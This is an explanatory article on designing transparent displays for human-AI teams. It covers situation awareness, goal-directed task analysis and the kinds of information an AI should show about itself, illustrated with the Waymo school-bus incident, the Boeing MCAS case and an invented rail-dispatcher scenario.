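# Designing transparent displays for human-AI teams: how to decide what an AI should show the people who work with it

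## What a transparent display is and what it is for

A transparent display is a screen or other interface that lets a person understand what an AI system is doing and predict what it will do next while the work is still going on. Pilots, control-room operators, drivers of partly automated cars and people who supervise software agents depend on such displays because they see little of the AI otherwise. The hard part of designing one is choosing what to show, because an AI system holds far more information than anyone can take in. A display that shows the vital item among fifty others may be no more useful than one that leaves it out.

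On 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars passed the bus before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

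In effect, the agent had to decide whether to let the car carry on. The screen needed to show the bus, with its lights and stop arms large enough to make out. It also needed to show whether the car's sensors had detected the lights, how confident the car's classification was, and what the car would do if the agent answered "No". The prompt was worded as a question about the bus, but answering "No" let the car drive on. It also combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB's account does not describe what was on the agent's screen, and in March 2026 the board had not yet determined a probable cause. The case therefore illustrates the design problem but is not evidence against any particular display.

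### Situation awareness, mental models and reliance

The agent and the car form a human-AI team, which is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. The car sent its question to the agent, and the agent could affect what happened on the road only through the car. "Team" means only that neither side can do its part without the other, not that the AI is a colleague.

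Before answering, the agent needed situation awareness (SA). The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined the term in 1988, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report on AI in military operations, repeats her definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things that matter in a situation, here the red lights and the stop arms. Level 2 is understanding what they mean, here that Texas law forbids the car to pass. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, for instance that a child may step into the road. A person can fail at any level. An agent with a blurred picture fails at level 1, while one who sees the lights but thinks that oncoming traffic may proceed fails at level 2, and a sharper picture would not help. The report cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from several fields, where SA predicted performance, though a count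 of positive results does not measure how strong the link is.

A mental model is a person's lasting beliefs about how a system works. After months in the job, an agent might believe that the car asks about buses only when it cannot make out the lights. That belief is part of the agent's mental model, and it may well be wrong. Knowing that this particular car is now standing in the left lane and waiting for an answer is SA. Endsley (2023) explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that SA depends on the mental model, which directs a person's attention and helps them work out what a cue implies and what will happen next. An outdated model therefore produces poor SA even from good data. About a month before the Austin incident, Waymo had notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. After such an update, anyone who has learned how the cars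 behave may have to learn it again, perhaps without realizing it.

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Reading a prompt beside six camera feeds, a map and a list of detected objects takes up more capacity than reading the same prompt beside one clear picture, and leaves less for judging the bus. Every item on a display adds to this workload, which is the main reason not to show everything.

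Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output. It is appropriate when the person accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Neither label fits the Austin agent, because the car had sent only a question. If the car had reported an active school bus and proposed to wait, an agent who overruled it would have under-relied. If it had reported that the signals were off, an agent who agreed without looking would have over-relied.

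Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, but people need much the same information for both. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) separates general confidence in a system from confidence in it in the current situation. She ties the second to whether the system is working, is getting good data, is within the conditions its designers programmed it for, and will act in ways that meet the user's goals. Because these can change from one minute to the next, training cannot settle them in advance, which is a large part of the case for showing them on a display.

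### Transparency and explainability

People who ask for "understandable AI" may want display transparency or explainability. Display transparency is the degree to which a display lets its user understand and predict the AI during the work. Explainability is the AI's ability to give the reasons for an output, usually afterward. A car has a transparent display if it shows the driver that it has detected the lorry ahead and is about to change lanes. If the car brakes sharply under a bridge and the driver later looks at a heatmap of the image regions that triggered the braking, the heatmap is an explanation.

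The National Academies committee treats display transparency and explainability as components of one larger property. It defines that property as "the understandability and predictability of the system", a phrase from a 2003 design manual. The two components differ mostly in when they help. In fast work, people have no time to read explanations, so explanations mainly improve their mental model of the system for later decisions, while the current decision depends on the real-time display. When there is more time, both can directly inform the decision. This is the committee's opinion, not an experimental result, but it is hard to see how a pilot with seconds to act could use a page of reasons.

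Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, makes the same distinction, describing transparency as current and prospective and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective". The qualifier "primarily" is needed because an AI's grounds for a recommendation describe reasoning it has already done, but reach the person before they decide what to do. Transparency can also include the AI's reasons. In a set of slides, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) lists what a supervisor has to understand in real time: the logic behind the AI's present behaviour, what it knows and does not know about the situation, what it is doing, what it will do soon and where its limits lie. The same statement of reasoning can therefore serve either purpose, and it contributes to transparency if it appears in the working display and helps the person judge what comes next.

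Another reason to distinguish explanation from transparency is that an explanation can lead to over-reliance simply by being there. The National Academies committee points to studies in which explanations raised trust even when they gave the receiver no meaningful new information. Explanations are still useful, since without them a person may never form a sound mental model of a system that learned its behaviour from data. But adding an explanation feature is not enough to make a display transparent.

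Christopher Miller, whom the committee cites, disagrees with the emphasis on real time. He argues that people doing demanding military work have too little attention to spare to evaluate an AI as it runs, so they must gain their understanding beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. The committee left the question open for research.

### Seeing into and seeing through

"Transparency" also has a nearly opposite meaning. In teleoperation and computer networking, engineers call a technology transparent when users do not notice it. A surgeon using a good remote manipulator, for example, feels as if they are touching the tissue directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US nuclear industry, call this seeing-through transparency. Seeing-into transparency makes the automation's goals, activities,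 inner workings and performance visible to the operator, and display transparency is always of this kind. They would prefer to call it by the old word "apparency", but that word has not caught on.

The two can lead to opposite designs for the same function, as Skraaning and colleagues illustrate with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had placed larger engines further forward and higher on the wing of an existing airframe, which made pilots more likely to pitch the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. To make the aircraft fly like its predecessors, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS worked silently, and Boeing left it out of the flight crew manual and the transition training, assuming that it was fail-safe and that pilots would never need to deal with it. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight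 302, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and both crews fought an automatic system whose actions they could not interpret.

Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay hidden. Like MCAS, electronic stability control in cars works unseen. It corrects for lost traction during braking and steering and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little technical reason to tell the driver about each correction. They even speculate that a silent MCAS might have been acceptable if it had required several sensors to agree, among other changes. Whether a function can be hidden seems to depend on whether a person will ever have to step in. If designers can rule that out, hiding the function reduces mental workload. If a person is the fallback when it fails, that person needs to see what it is doing. Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback but designed MCAS as if they would never have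 to step in.

### Why the display matters more as the AI improves

Forty years of research on automation suggests that the need for a good display does not shrink as the AI makes fewer mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice they would need to do it. People who watch an automated system instead of doing the work themselves also tend to lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call being out of the loop. They notice a failure late, and then need more time to understand what is happening before they can take over.

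The National Academies committee traces the problem to several causes that work together. People are poor at watching for rare events, and worse when they trust the system. The automation often gives little feedback about itself. And someone who only monitors is less mentally engaged than someone who acts. Of these causes, only the limited feedback is directly a fault of the display. Automation also leads people to turn to other tasks, often because it was bought to free them for that work.

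*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over manually. A related finding, the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation improves results when the automation works but makes them worse when it fails. The name refers to taller trees falling harder.

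Despite the conundrum, better automation can still make the team safer overall. Let *p* be the chance that the AI fails on a given occasion and *m* the chance that the person misses the failure, so that the chance of an uncaught failure is *p* × *m*. Suppose an improvement cuts *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while *m* rises from 10% to 50% because the person has stopped paying attention. Uncaught failures fall from 1 in 1,000 occasions to 1 in 2,000, even though the person now misses a larger share of the AI's failures. (These figures are invented, since the conundrum gives the direction of the change but no rates.) A display that brought *m* back to 10% would cut uncaught failures by a further four-fifths, to 1 in 10,000.

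*Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a review that found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation and interacting with it correctly. It also cites cases from power grids and oil drilling. These cases show that the problem kills people, but they don't show how many accidents the same automation prevented.

Endsley argues in the same paper that AI aggravates the problem. Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer can write down and a trainee can study. A system that learned from data has no such rules to inspect, and its behaviour may change with the next update, so training goes out of date and the display has to supply what the training no longer covers. People are also bad at noticing when they have lost awareness of the situation. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation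 between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the Autopilot feature improved their SA, while 45% reported increased complacency and 21% over-reliance. These are self-reports, and both beliefs may be true at different moments. Endsley suggests that Autopilot makes awareness more variable, better when drivers use their spare attention to look around and worse when their minds wander. Some of the paper's other evidence concerns ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 and is now out of date. The conundrum does not depend on weak AI, however, because the overseer's difficulties are expected to grow as reliability rises.

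Any display can do only so much about this. As the National Academies committee notes, greater transparency helps only once the person's attention is on the AI, and much of the out-of-the-loop problem is that their attention is elsewhere. In Austin, the prompt had already called on the agent, who still answered wrongly.

### Situation Awareness-Oriented Design

The best-developed method for deciding what such a display should contain is Endsley's Situation Awareness-Oriented Design (SAOD). It grew out of the 1988 definition of SA as perceiving, understanding and projecting particular things, since a designer can find out what those things are for a given job and build the display around them. *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Bolte and Jones, 2003) set out the method for fields including aviation, air traffic control, nuclear power and medicine. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023)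 later presented SAOD as a systematic way to develop transparent AI displays, using a Tesla's automated driving functions as its example. The third edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness*, by Endsley and Jones, appeared in 2025.

SAOD has three parts. First, the designer analyses requirements using goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), which breaks a job into goals, decisions and the information each decision needs. Second, the designer lays out the display by a set of principles; SA Technologies' *Design*, a page from the company that Endsley heads, counts more than 50. Third, the designer measures the SA that the display produces, typically by freezing a simulation and asking the user about it, a method called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The company describes its techniques as proven and validated, but it also sells them, and Endsley's own publications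 supply much of the evidence that the National Academies cite on SA. Endsley, Bolte and Jones do, however, call objective evaluation the "third major building block" of the process, because their principles do not determine a single design and because research lags behind new technology, so designers are often surprised by which features fail in use.

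## Deriving information requirements from a person's goals and decisions

In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley explains that designers have to work out what situation awareness means in a particular field before they can support it. Goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), the first part of SAOD, does this mostly through interviews. The analyst records the results as a tree, with the overall purpose of the job at the top, decisions further down and information requirements at the bottom. An information requirement is something a person must know to make a given decision, stated without reference to any screen or technology.

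Endsley first published the method in 1993, and she and her colleague Debra Jones wrote detailed instructions for it in Robert Hoffman's manual *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). The example here is a rail dispatcher whose AI proposes new timetables when something disrupts traffic. The case is invented, including its goal tree and all its times, but the work resembles that described in *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (1999), for which Roth, Malsch and colleagues watched dispatchers at two US centres and interviewed experienced staff.

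### Finding the goals

An analysis covers one role at a time, because people who work side by side may need different information. Bolstad, Riley and colleagues took this approach to a large military team in *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams*, analysing the goals and requirements of individual officers. At one of the centres that Roth and colleagues visited, seven dispatchers worked in one room. Each was responsible for a different territory and communicated by radio with train drivers and track crews. The constructed case concerns the dispatcher for one territory. A supervisor who sets the AI's priorities and the foreman of a track crew would each need a separate analysis.

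The analyst first reads job descriptions and manuals to learn the vocabulary, then interviews experienced people one at a time. Jones and Endsley advise against group interviews because the most talkative person can dominate. They recommend sessions of no more than two hours with two interviewers, so that one can review the notes while the other asks questions. They also warn that the preparatory reading can give interviewers a fixed idea of the goals and lead them to listen only for confirmation.

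Separating goals from tasks takes judgement. In this method, a goal takes mental effort and is essential to the job, like keeping track crews safe. Filling in a form or calling a colleague is a task. Experts often mention tasks when an interviewer asks about goals, so the analyst has to find out what each task is for. One test is whether the item would still apply if the equipment changed. Jones and Endsley give the example of navigation. Pilots navigate very differently in an automated cockpit, but they still need to know where the aircraft is and how far it is off course.

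After the first interviews the analyst sorts the notes into groups and drafts a tree. Most jobs have three to six main goals. The dispatcher's tree might begin like this:

- Overall goal: move trains through the territory safely and on time
  - 1.0 Keep trains and track crews safe
    - 1.1 Keep trains apart
    - 1.2 Protect crews working on the track
  - 2.0 Keep traffic moving
    - 2.1 Anticipate delays
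    - 2.2 Re-plan after a disruption
  - 3.0 Give maintenance crews the track time they need

The numbers make the tree easier to discuss. They do not indicate order or importance.

### From decisions to information requirements

Under each subgoal, the analyst writes the decisions it involves as questions. In Jones and Endsley's view, a decision question should make the person combine information to understand how the situation affects the goal. For subgoal 2.2, they would normally reject "Should I accept this plan?" because it invites a yes or a no. "How will this plan affect my trains and crews, compared with the alternatives?" fits their rule better. The dispatcher still ends by accepting or rejecting the plan, but this wording brings out what the answer depends on. The rule is not strict, and their own extract from an analysis for army intelligence officers includes the question "Can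 I safely deploy my assets?"

The analyst then asks what the expert needs to know to answer the question and sorts the replies by SA level. Experts tend to name raw data, so the analyst next asks what the data are for. A pilot who asks for altitude needs it partly to judge how far the aircraft is from its assigned altitude and from the terrain, which are both level 2 requirements. If the expert starts with a broad judgement, such as the enemy's strength, the analyst works down to the facts behind it. One dispatcher told Roth and colleagues that trains might be "coming at me out of order", which would mean a lot of re-planning. The order in which trains will arrive is a level 3 requirement, and an analyst would then ask about the positions, speeds and delays it depends on.

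Suppose that a freight train with a failing engine is crawling along track 1. At 14:06 an inspector reports a broken rail on track 2, and the dispatcher closes that track. At 14:14 the AI proposes sending a passenger train around the freight train on track 2. The AI made this plan from data collected at 14:03. To judge it, the dispatcher needs to know at least the following:

| SA level | Information requirements for judging the plan |
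|---|---|
| 1: perceiving | Which tracks are closed, and since when; where each train is and how fast it is moving; where crews are working; the routes and times in the plan; the age of the data behind it |
| 2: understanding | Which trains the plan delays; whether it allows for every current closure; whether each crew is on the track closed for it; what the plan gives up, such as announced platforms |
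| 3: projecting | Each train's delay in 30 minutes, under this plan and under the alternatives; the order in which trains will reach the next territory; the last moment to decide |

Level 2 requirements usually combine several from level 1. The data behind this plan are three minutes older than the closure, so the AI cannot have allowed for it. Even if the data were newer than the closure, the plan might not allow for it, because the AI's data feed might not include closures of this kind. The dispatcher therefore needs to know whether the plan allows for the closure, not just how old the data are.

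*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the last moment to decide, for power grids, as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Say the passenger train reaches the crossover between the tracks at 14:30, and the dispatcher needs 5 minutes to set the route and tell the drivers. The last moment to accept the plan is then 14:25. The alternative is to move the freight train into a siding before 14:30, which takes 12 minutes, so the dispatcher must choose that by 14:18. Rejecting the plan at 14:20 would leave the passenger train stuck behind the freight train. The dispatcher therefore has four minutes to decide while both options are open, although the plan on its own seems to allow eleven. An analyst who wrote down only "time left to accept" would miss the earlier deadline, but would find it by asking about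 alternatives in the decision question.

### Merging the interviews and checking the tree

The published instructions give less detail on how to turn interview notes into a single tree. Catherine Dulude, a human factors specialist, found no details in the papers she had reviewed, so she asked about it in *Goal Directed Task Analysis* (2024), a thread on a professional society's forum. Endsley replied that analysts usually draft the tree from the first interview and their background knowledge, then add to it and restructure it after each later interview. Different experts focus on different goals, so the gaps in the draft show what to ask next. Another forum member, Guliz Tokadli, had followed a similar process but also used software to tag the material and see where the sources agreed. Tokadli went through the tags with engineers from other disciplines to reduce bias, and left the final review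 to the system's main users.

Jones and Endsley suggest that in the later interviews the analyst show each expert the main goals and then one branch, since the whole tree can be overwhelming. The analyst merges goals that turn out to be the same and moves a goal up the tree if several people treat it as important. When a set of requirements recurs in many places, as weather does in military planning, the analyst describes it once and refers back to it.

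To validate the finished tree, a larger group of experts checks it for errors and omissions. If one expert never uses an item but others do, it stays in, because some experts have not encountered every situation the job can produce. This protects requirements that matter only in rare emergencies, but it also makes items easier to add than to remove. The analyst should also watch experienced people do the job, either for real or in a simulator. Everything they do and all the information they look for should correspond to something in the tree, and the analyst follows up on anything that does not.

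### Why requirements leave out the technology

An information requirement states what a person must know and leaves open how they find out. Jones and Endsley ask experts what they would ideally like to know, even if no present system can provide it, because an analysis limited to existing equipment would miss needs that the equipment does not meet. Analysts can easily list devices instead. For example, *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) lists an electronic chart display among the requirements for deciding where to begin a turn. A designer who took that entry literally would keep the display without learning what pilots look for on it.

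GDTA and hierarchical task analysis differ less than the common contrast between goals and tasks suggests. Annett and Duncan introduced hierarchical task analysis in 1967 to find the sources of performance problems, both physical and cognitive. Like GDTA, it starts from goals and breaks them into subgoals, but it then adds the operations and procedures for each, according to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). Jones and Endsley object that traditional task analysis concentrates on physical work and assumes a fixed sequence. Their criticism better fits procedural task analysis, which, according to *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification*, sets out steps in order and typically records what a person is doing rather than thinking.

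For the dispatcher's decision, a hierarchical task analysis might list four operations: open the plan, compare it with the track diagram, accept or reject it, and tell the drivers. This list would help someone write a procedure, and the online guide *hierarchical task analysis* recommends the method as a starting point for studying errors. But a designer can't tell from "compare it with the track diagram" which facts would count against the plan. The method can be combined with GDTA, as when Haffaci and colleagues used a hierarchical task analysis of docking to prepare their GDTA interviews.

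A dispatcher needs to know whether each crew is on the track that was closed for it. A task list would probably miss this requirement, because the listed tasks would be to take the crew's request, block the track and confirm. Roth and colleagues report a case in which a dispatcher overheard a flagman telling a track crew that it was "OK to come out of the lot at Endels". Endels was on the far side of a live track, and the flagman had asked the dispatcher to close a different one. The dispatcher set the signals to stop oncoming trains and called the flagman. Completing the listed tasks would not have revealed the danger.

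Adding "monitor the radio" to the list, as a thorough analyst might have done, would have tied the requirement to the radio. Railways were then considering digital data links, which could relieve crowded radio channels and reduce errors in reading long forms aloud. These links often worked as private channels. A designer working from a list of the messages sent to dispatchers could have moved them all to the new system and thereby stopped dispatchers from overhearing a crew in the wrong place. Someone working from the requirement itself would see that the new system also had to meet it. Roth and colleagues suggest a data link that broadcasts to everyone concerned. Sensors that report where crews are might also work.

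### What changes when the AI takes over part of the job

Adding an AI changes the dispatcher's decisions but not the goals, since trains must still run safely and on time. How much the decisions change depends on what the AI does. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of the Swiss and German railways, describe two arrangements that operators are exploring. In one, an AI assistant proposes new schedules or checks people's proposals, and people judge its plans against operational priorities and context that the AI lacks. In the other, the AI detects the problem, chooses a response and carries it out on its own, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the rules for which trains go first.

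In the constructed case the dispatcher works under the first arrangement. Subgoal 2.2 now needs some decisions that no dispatcher faced before:

- How far can I trust the AI in a disruption like this one?
- What should I check in the time available?
- What would make me intervene once the plan is running?
- What must be in place before I hand control back?

Each decision has its own information requirements. To decide what to check, for instance, the dispatcher needs to know which inputs the AI did not have. Before handing back control, the dispatcher needs to know whether the AI has received the closure of track 2 and any changes made by hand, because otherwise it may undo them. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* distinguishes three kinds of situation awareness (SA) that people in this position need: taskwork SA (awareness of the work itself), agent SA (awareness of the AI) and teamwork SA (awareness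 of how the people and the AI are working together).

Under the second arrangement, nobody accepts or rejects individual plans, so intervention becomes the main concern. But most of the old requirements remain. A dispatcher who does not know where the crews are cannot tell that the AI is about to send a train toward one of them. Giving a task to an AI removes a requirement only if the person will never have to judge the result or take the task back, an assumption that proved wrong with Boeing's MCAS. Otherwise, adding an AI makes the list of requirements longer, even when it leaves the person with less to do.

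### Cost and missing knowledge

GDTA takes a lot of expert time, but not a prohibitive amount. Jones and Endsley say that an analysis commonly takes 3 to 10 sessions, or at most 20 hours if each session lasts two hours, not counting validation. Haffaci and colleagues interviewed eight ship pilots for one to two hours each about docking at a single wharf. According to the surgical guideline *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a cognitive task analysis, the broader family to which GDTA belongs, can be expected to take three to six months and usually involve more than 15 experts. Interview hours exclude the analyst's work between sessions, when most of the sorting and redrawing happens.

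A more serious difficulty is that GDTA relies on people who do the job now, while many human-AI teams will do jobs that do not yet exist. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues advise practitioners to study the closest existing work and identify which needs will carry over. They see little value in asking people where they would like an AI to help unless those people understand what it can and cannot do. Defenders of GDTA can argue that goals outlast equipment and that the interviews already ask what information people would ideally want. Such interviews can identify what a train dispatcher needs to know about the trains and the track, but a dispatcher who has never used an AI planner is unlikely to ask how old its data are. The analyst therefore has to propose which decisions people will need to make about the AI, then test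 those proposals with experts using a prototype or simulation.

Sometimes designers have no similar work to study. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* describes a technique for new kinds of process control plant that begins with a formal breakdown of goals and the means of achieving them.

People who know a job well may not be able to describe everything they know. Hoffman's manual describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings were visible, a rule unlikely to appear in any official procedure. *Explicit or implicit situation awareness* (2016), a study of train traffic controllers, found that those with more experience tended to score lower on SAGAT, a test in which researchers freeze a simulation and ask participants questions. The experienced controllers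 may have relied on knowledge they could not easily put into words, but they may also have kept track of less, or the questions may have been about things they had learned to ignore. If the first explanation is right, interviews will miss some of what experts use, and the most experienced people may leave out the most.

Showing experts a draft can introduce another bias. Another chapter of Hoffman's manual, on models of how practitioners reason, warns that people who see a ready-made model may agree with it to please the interviewer. GDTA analysts show their draft trees in every later interview, so they seem to run the same risk. Watching people work is the best check Jones and Endsley offer, because what people do and look for does not depend on what they say about the draft. Haffaci and colleagues could not do this during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they acknowledge that relying on the pilots'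 memories may have biased their results.

### Disagreement between analysts, and between goals

Two analysts can produce different trees for the same job. Jones and Endsley admit "a fair degree of subjectivity" but say that all forms of cognitive task analysis share the problem. To see how widespread it was, Nasser-Dine (2021), in *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, reviewed 87 papers on GDTA published between 1993 and 2019. None of them stated rules for assigning requirements to SA levels. One military study put "enemy strength" at level 2 and "enemy combat power" at level 3 without explaining the difference. An air traffic control study that Endsley co-wrote put "projected time in airspace" at level 2, although projection is by definition level 3.

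Endsley and Jones reply that the levels are only an aid to thinking and that analysts should not spend long on them. For example, the distance between two aircraft belongs to level 2 if it is the present distance and to level 3 if it is the distance further along their paths. Their advice seems right for the dispatcher's display, because "last moment to decide" is still on the list if an analyst puts it under level 2, while omitting it would leave a real gap. Nasser-Dine objects that designers use the levels again later, so a wrong label can lead to the wrong repair. If a test shows that users failed to notice something, the remedy may be a better alert, but if they failed to project what would happen, it may be a predictive display.

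Nasser-Dine proposed sorting rules taken from ISO 15939, an international standard on measurement, and tried them on extracts from two earlier analyses. Clearer rules would make the labels more consistent, but they would not show whether the list of requirements was complete. A better test of the method would be to have two analysts interview different experts in the same job, then compare what each analyst left out. The 87-paper review shows that analysts label inconsistently, but not that they would miss different requirements.

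Experts may also disagree about the goals themselves. Lo, Pluyter and Meijer (2016), in *Individual markers of resilience in train traffic control*, asked 22 Dutch controllers to rank a list of performance indicators drawn up by six senior colleagues. Only 14% ranked arrival punctuality, the organisation's main goal, first. A GDTA can include every goal the controllers name, but it cannot determine which should take priority. Suppose the AI plans for punctual arrivals while the dispatcher cares more about keeping trains at their announced platforms. The dispatcher may then reject a plan that serves the railway's main goal, even though neither the AI nor the dispatcher has the facts wrong. Meeting the requirement to know what the plan gives up would at least make that conflict visible.

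GDTA also does not rank the requirements. Jones and Endsley chose this because priorities change with the situation. For example, a crew's position matters little until a plan sends a train toward it. They argue that the tree still shows which information belongs together and which events should make a person switch from one goal to another. But the analysis of docking a ship at one wharf produced 116 requirements, and the designer needs some other way to choose among them.

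## What people need to know about the AI itself

Interviews with dispatchers who have never used an AI planner will miss some of what they would need to know about one. An analyst can fill the gaps using human factors researchers' general lists of what an automated system should show about itself.

### Awareness of the work, the AI and the team

The three kinds of SA in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* cover the work, the AI and the coordination between people and AI. A single event can create a requirement of each kind. When the inspector reports the broken rail on track 2, the dispatcher needs to know:

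- that track 2 is closed (taskwork SA)
- whether the AI has received the closure (agent SA)
- whose job it is to enter closures into the AI's data (teamwork SA)

A dispatcher with only taskwork SA could reject the 14:14 plan, because it sends a train over the broken rail. But they would not know that the next plan may have the same fault, because that depends on what data the AI has received since. If the dispatcher expects the signalling system to send track closures to the AI, while the railway expects the dispatcher to type them in, the AI will not receive the closure and will keep proposing track 2.

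*Ironies of artificial intelligence* gives Endsley's fullest list of what an AI should make visible. The list includes the information the AI takes in, how it interprets that information and what it projects will happen, which correspond to the three levels of a person's situation awareness. It also includes the AI's mode, its goals and assigned functions, how well it is performing, whether it can handle present and coming situations, and what it will do next.

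A user who can see the AI's picture of the situation can compare it with their own. The National Academies committee expects the two to differ often, because people and AI systems draw on different sensors and sources and interpret them differently. In the constructed case, the dispatcher has the inspector's report, but the AI may never receive it. The two pictures need to match only on the facts that both the person and the AI depend on. Both need information about the closure, but the dispatcher doesn't need the thousands of timetables that the AI discarded.

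### The main lists

In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See proposed that people's trust in automation depends on what they know about its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do, process is how it works, and performance is how well it does the job, now and in the past. For the dispatcher's planner, the purpose might be to reduce delay, the process might be a search for the timetable with the least total delay, and the performance might be the share of recent plans that dispatchers could carry out unchanged. Performance is the most likely of the three to change during a shift, so it is the most important to display.

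Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory built on these ideas in 2014 with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. They combined them with Endsley's levels of SA and a computing framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, set out three levels of information that an agent should convey:

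- Level 1: its current state, goals, intentions and plans
- Level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account
- Level 3: its projections, with the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty

One example is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. At level 1, its display included its location, goal, remaining resources and what it had detected the soldiers doing. Level 2 added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 added its predicted resource use and arrival time.

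The SAT levels are easy to confuse with the levels of SA because they are numbered the same way. A person's SA builds up from level 1 to level 3, but Chen and colleagues describe the SAT levels as independent. SAT level 2 is a category of information about the agent, and displaying it does not guarantee that anyone reaches level 2 SA.

In 2018 they also extended the model to cover two-way communication. Suppose an agent shows that its plan satisfies three constraints, and a person knows from other sources that one no longer matters. The person can tell the agent to drop that constraint and may get a better plan. This works only if the display shows the constraints and lets the person change them.

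Joseph Lyons had already separated the two directions in a 2013 model of human-robot transparency. Alonso and de la Puente (2018) explain in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* that robot-to-human transparency concerns what people can learn about the robot's intentions, task and decision logic, and about the surrounding conditions that may limit it. Robot-of-human transparency concerns the robot's information about people, such as their workload and their share of the task.

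Dispatchers may need to know what the AI has recorded about them, though few would think to ask. Suppose the planner holds back minor warnings whenever its software classes the dispatcher as overloaded. A dispatcher who didn't know this could take the absence of warnings to mean that nothing was wrong.

The National Academies committee combined seven such lists, including SAT, Lyons's model, Lee and See's three categories and Endsley's own, in one table arranged mostly by SA level. Six kinds of information recur. For the dispatcher, they might come to this:

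| Information about the AI | What the dispatcher would need to know |
|---|---|
| State | Whether it is still planning, waiting for an answer or already setting routes |
| Goals | That it is minimising total delay, even at the cost of platform changes |
| Plans | The route and times it proposes for each train |
| Reasons | That it chose track 2 because a slow freight train is on track 1 and track 2 was open at 14:03 |
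| Limits | That its data feed leaves out some kinds of closure |
| Predicted actions | What it will do at 14:25 if nobody has answered |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. SAT borrows from Lee and See, Endsley, and later work by Lyons. No one has shown that the six kinds of information are the right ones, for example by studying what people didn't know when they misjudged an AI.

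The lists differ more on less central items. Endsley and the psychologist Christopher Wickens want the display to show which raw data the AI is using, so that users can notice what it has left out. Lyons adds environmental conditions that may impair the AI. Lee and See include the AI's past performance, as does the original SAT model. The dispatcher in the constructed case would benefit most from seeing which raw data the AI is using, because the plan's fault comes from a missing input.

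### Four kinds of uncertainty

Most of the lists also include the AI's confidence or uncertainty, often as a single item. The National Academies committee, following the 2012 edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness*, distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty that a user may need to know about.

Data uncertainty comes from missing, old, conflicting or ambiguous data, or from unreliable sensors. For example, the freight train's reported position may be two minutes old. Comprehension uncertainty arises when the system combines or classifies the data. The train is certainly slow, but the AI may attribute this to a failing engine when the driver is obeying a speed restriction. Projection uncertainty concerns what will happen next, such as how long the train will take to reach the siding. Decision uncertainty is doubt about whether a chosen action will bring the result the person wants.

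Projection uncertainty can exist without decision uncertainty. Suppose the move into the siding, estimated at 12 minutes, could take from 10 to 14, and the passenger train needs track 1 at 14:30. If the dispatcher gives the order at 14:15, the track will be clear between 14:25 and 14:29, in time for the train. If the dispatcher gives it at 14:18, the track will be clear between 14:28 and 14:32, and the train may have to wait. The projection is equally uncertain in both cases, but the outcome is uncertain only in the second. To be sure the track is clear in time, the dispatcher must give the order by 14:16, two minutes before the deadline calculated from the 12-minute estimate.

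A single confidence figure hides these differences and may omit the most important uncertainty. The planner could report 95% confidence in its plan because the projected train movements are reliable, but that figure would depend on data from 14:03, when track 2 was open. With the track closed, the plan cannot work. The committee notes that people's confidence in an AI's output affects how likely they are to act on it, so a figure that covers only the train movements could lead the dispatcher to accept a useless plan.

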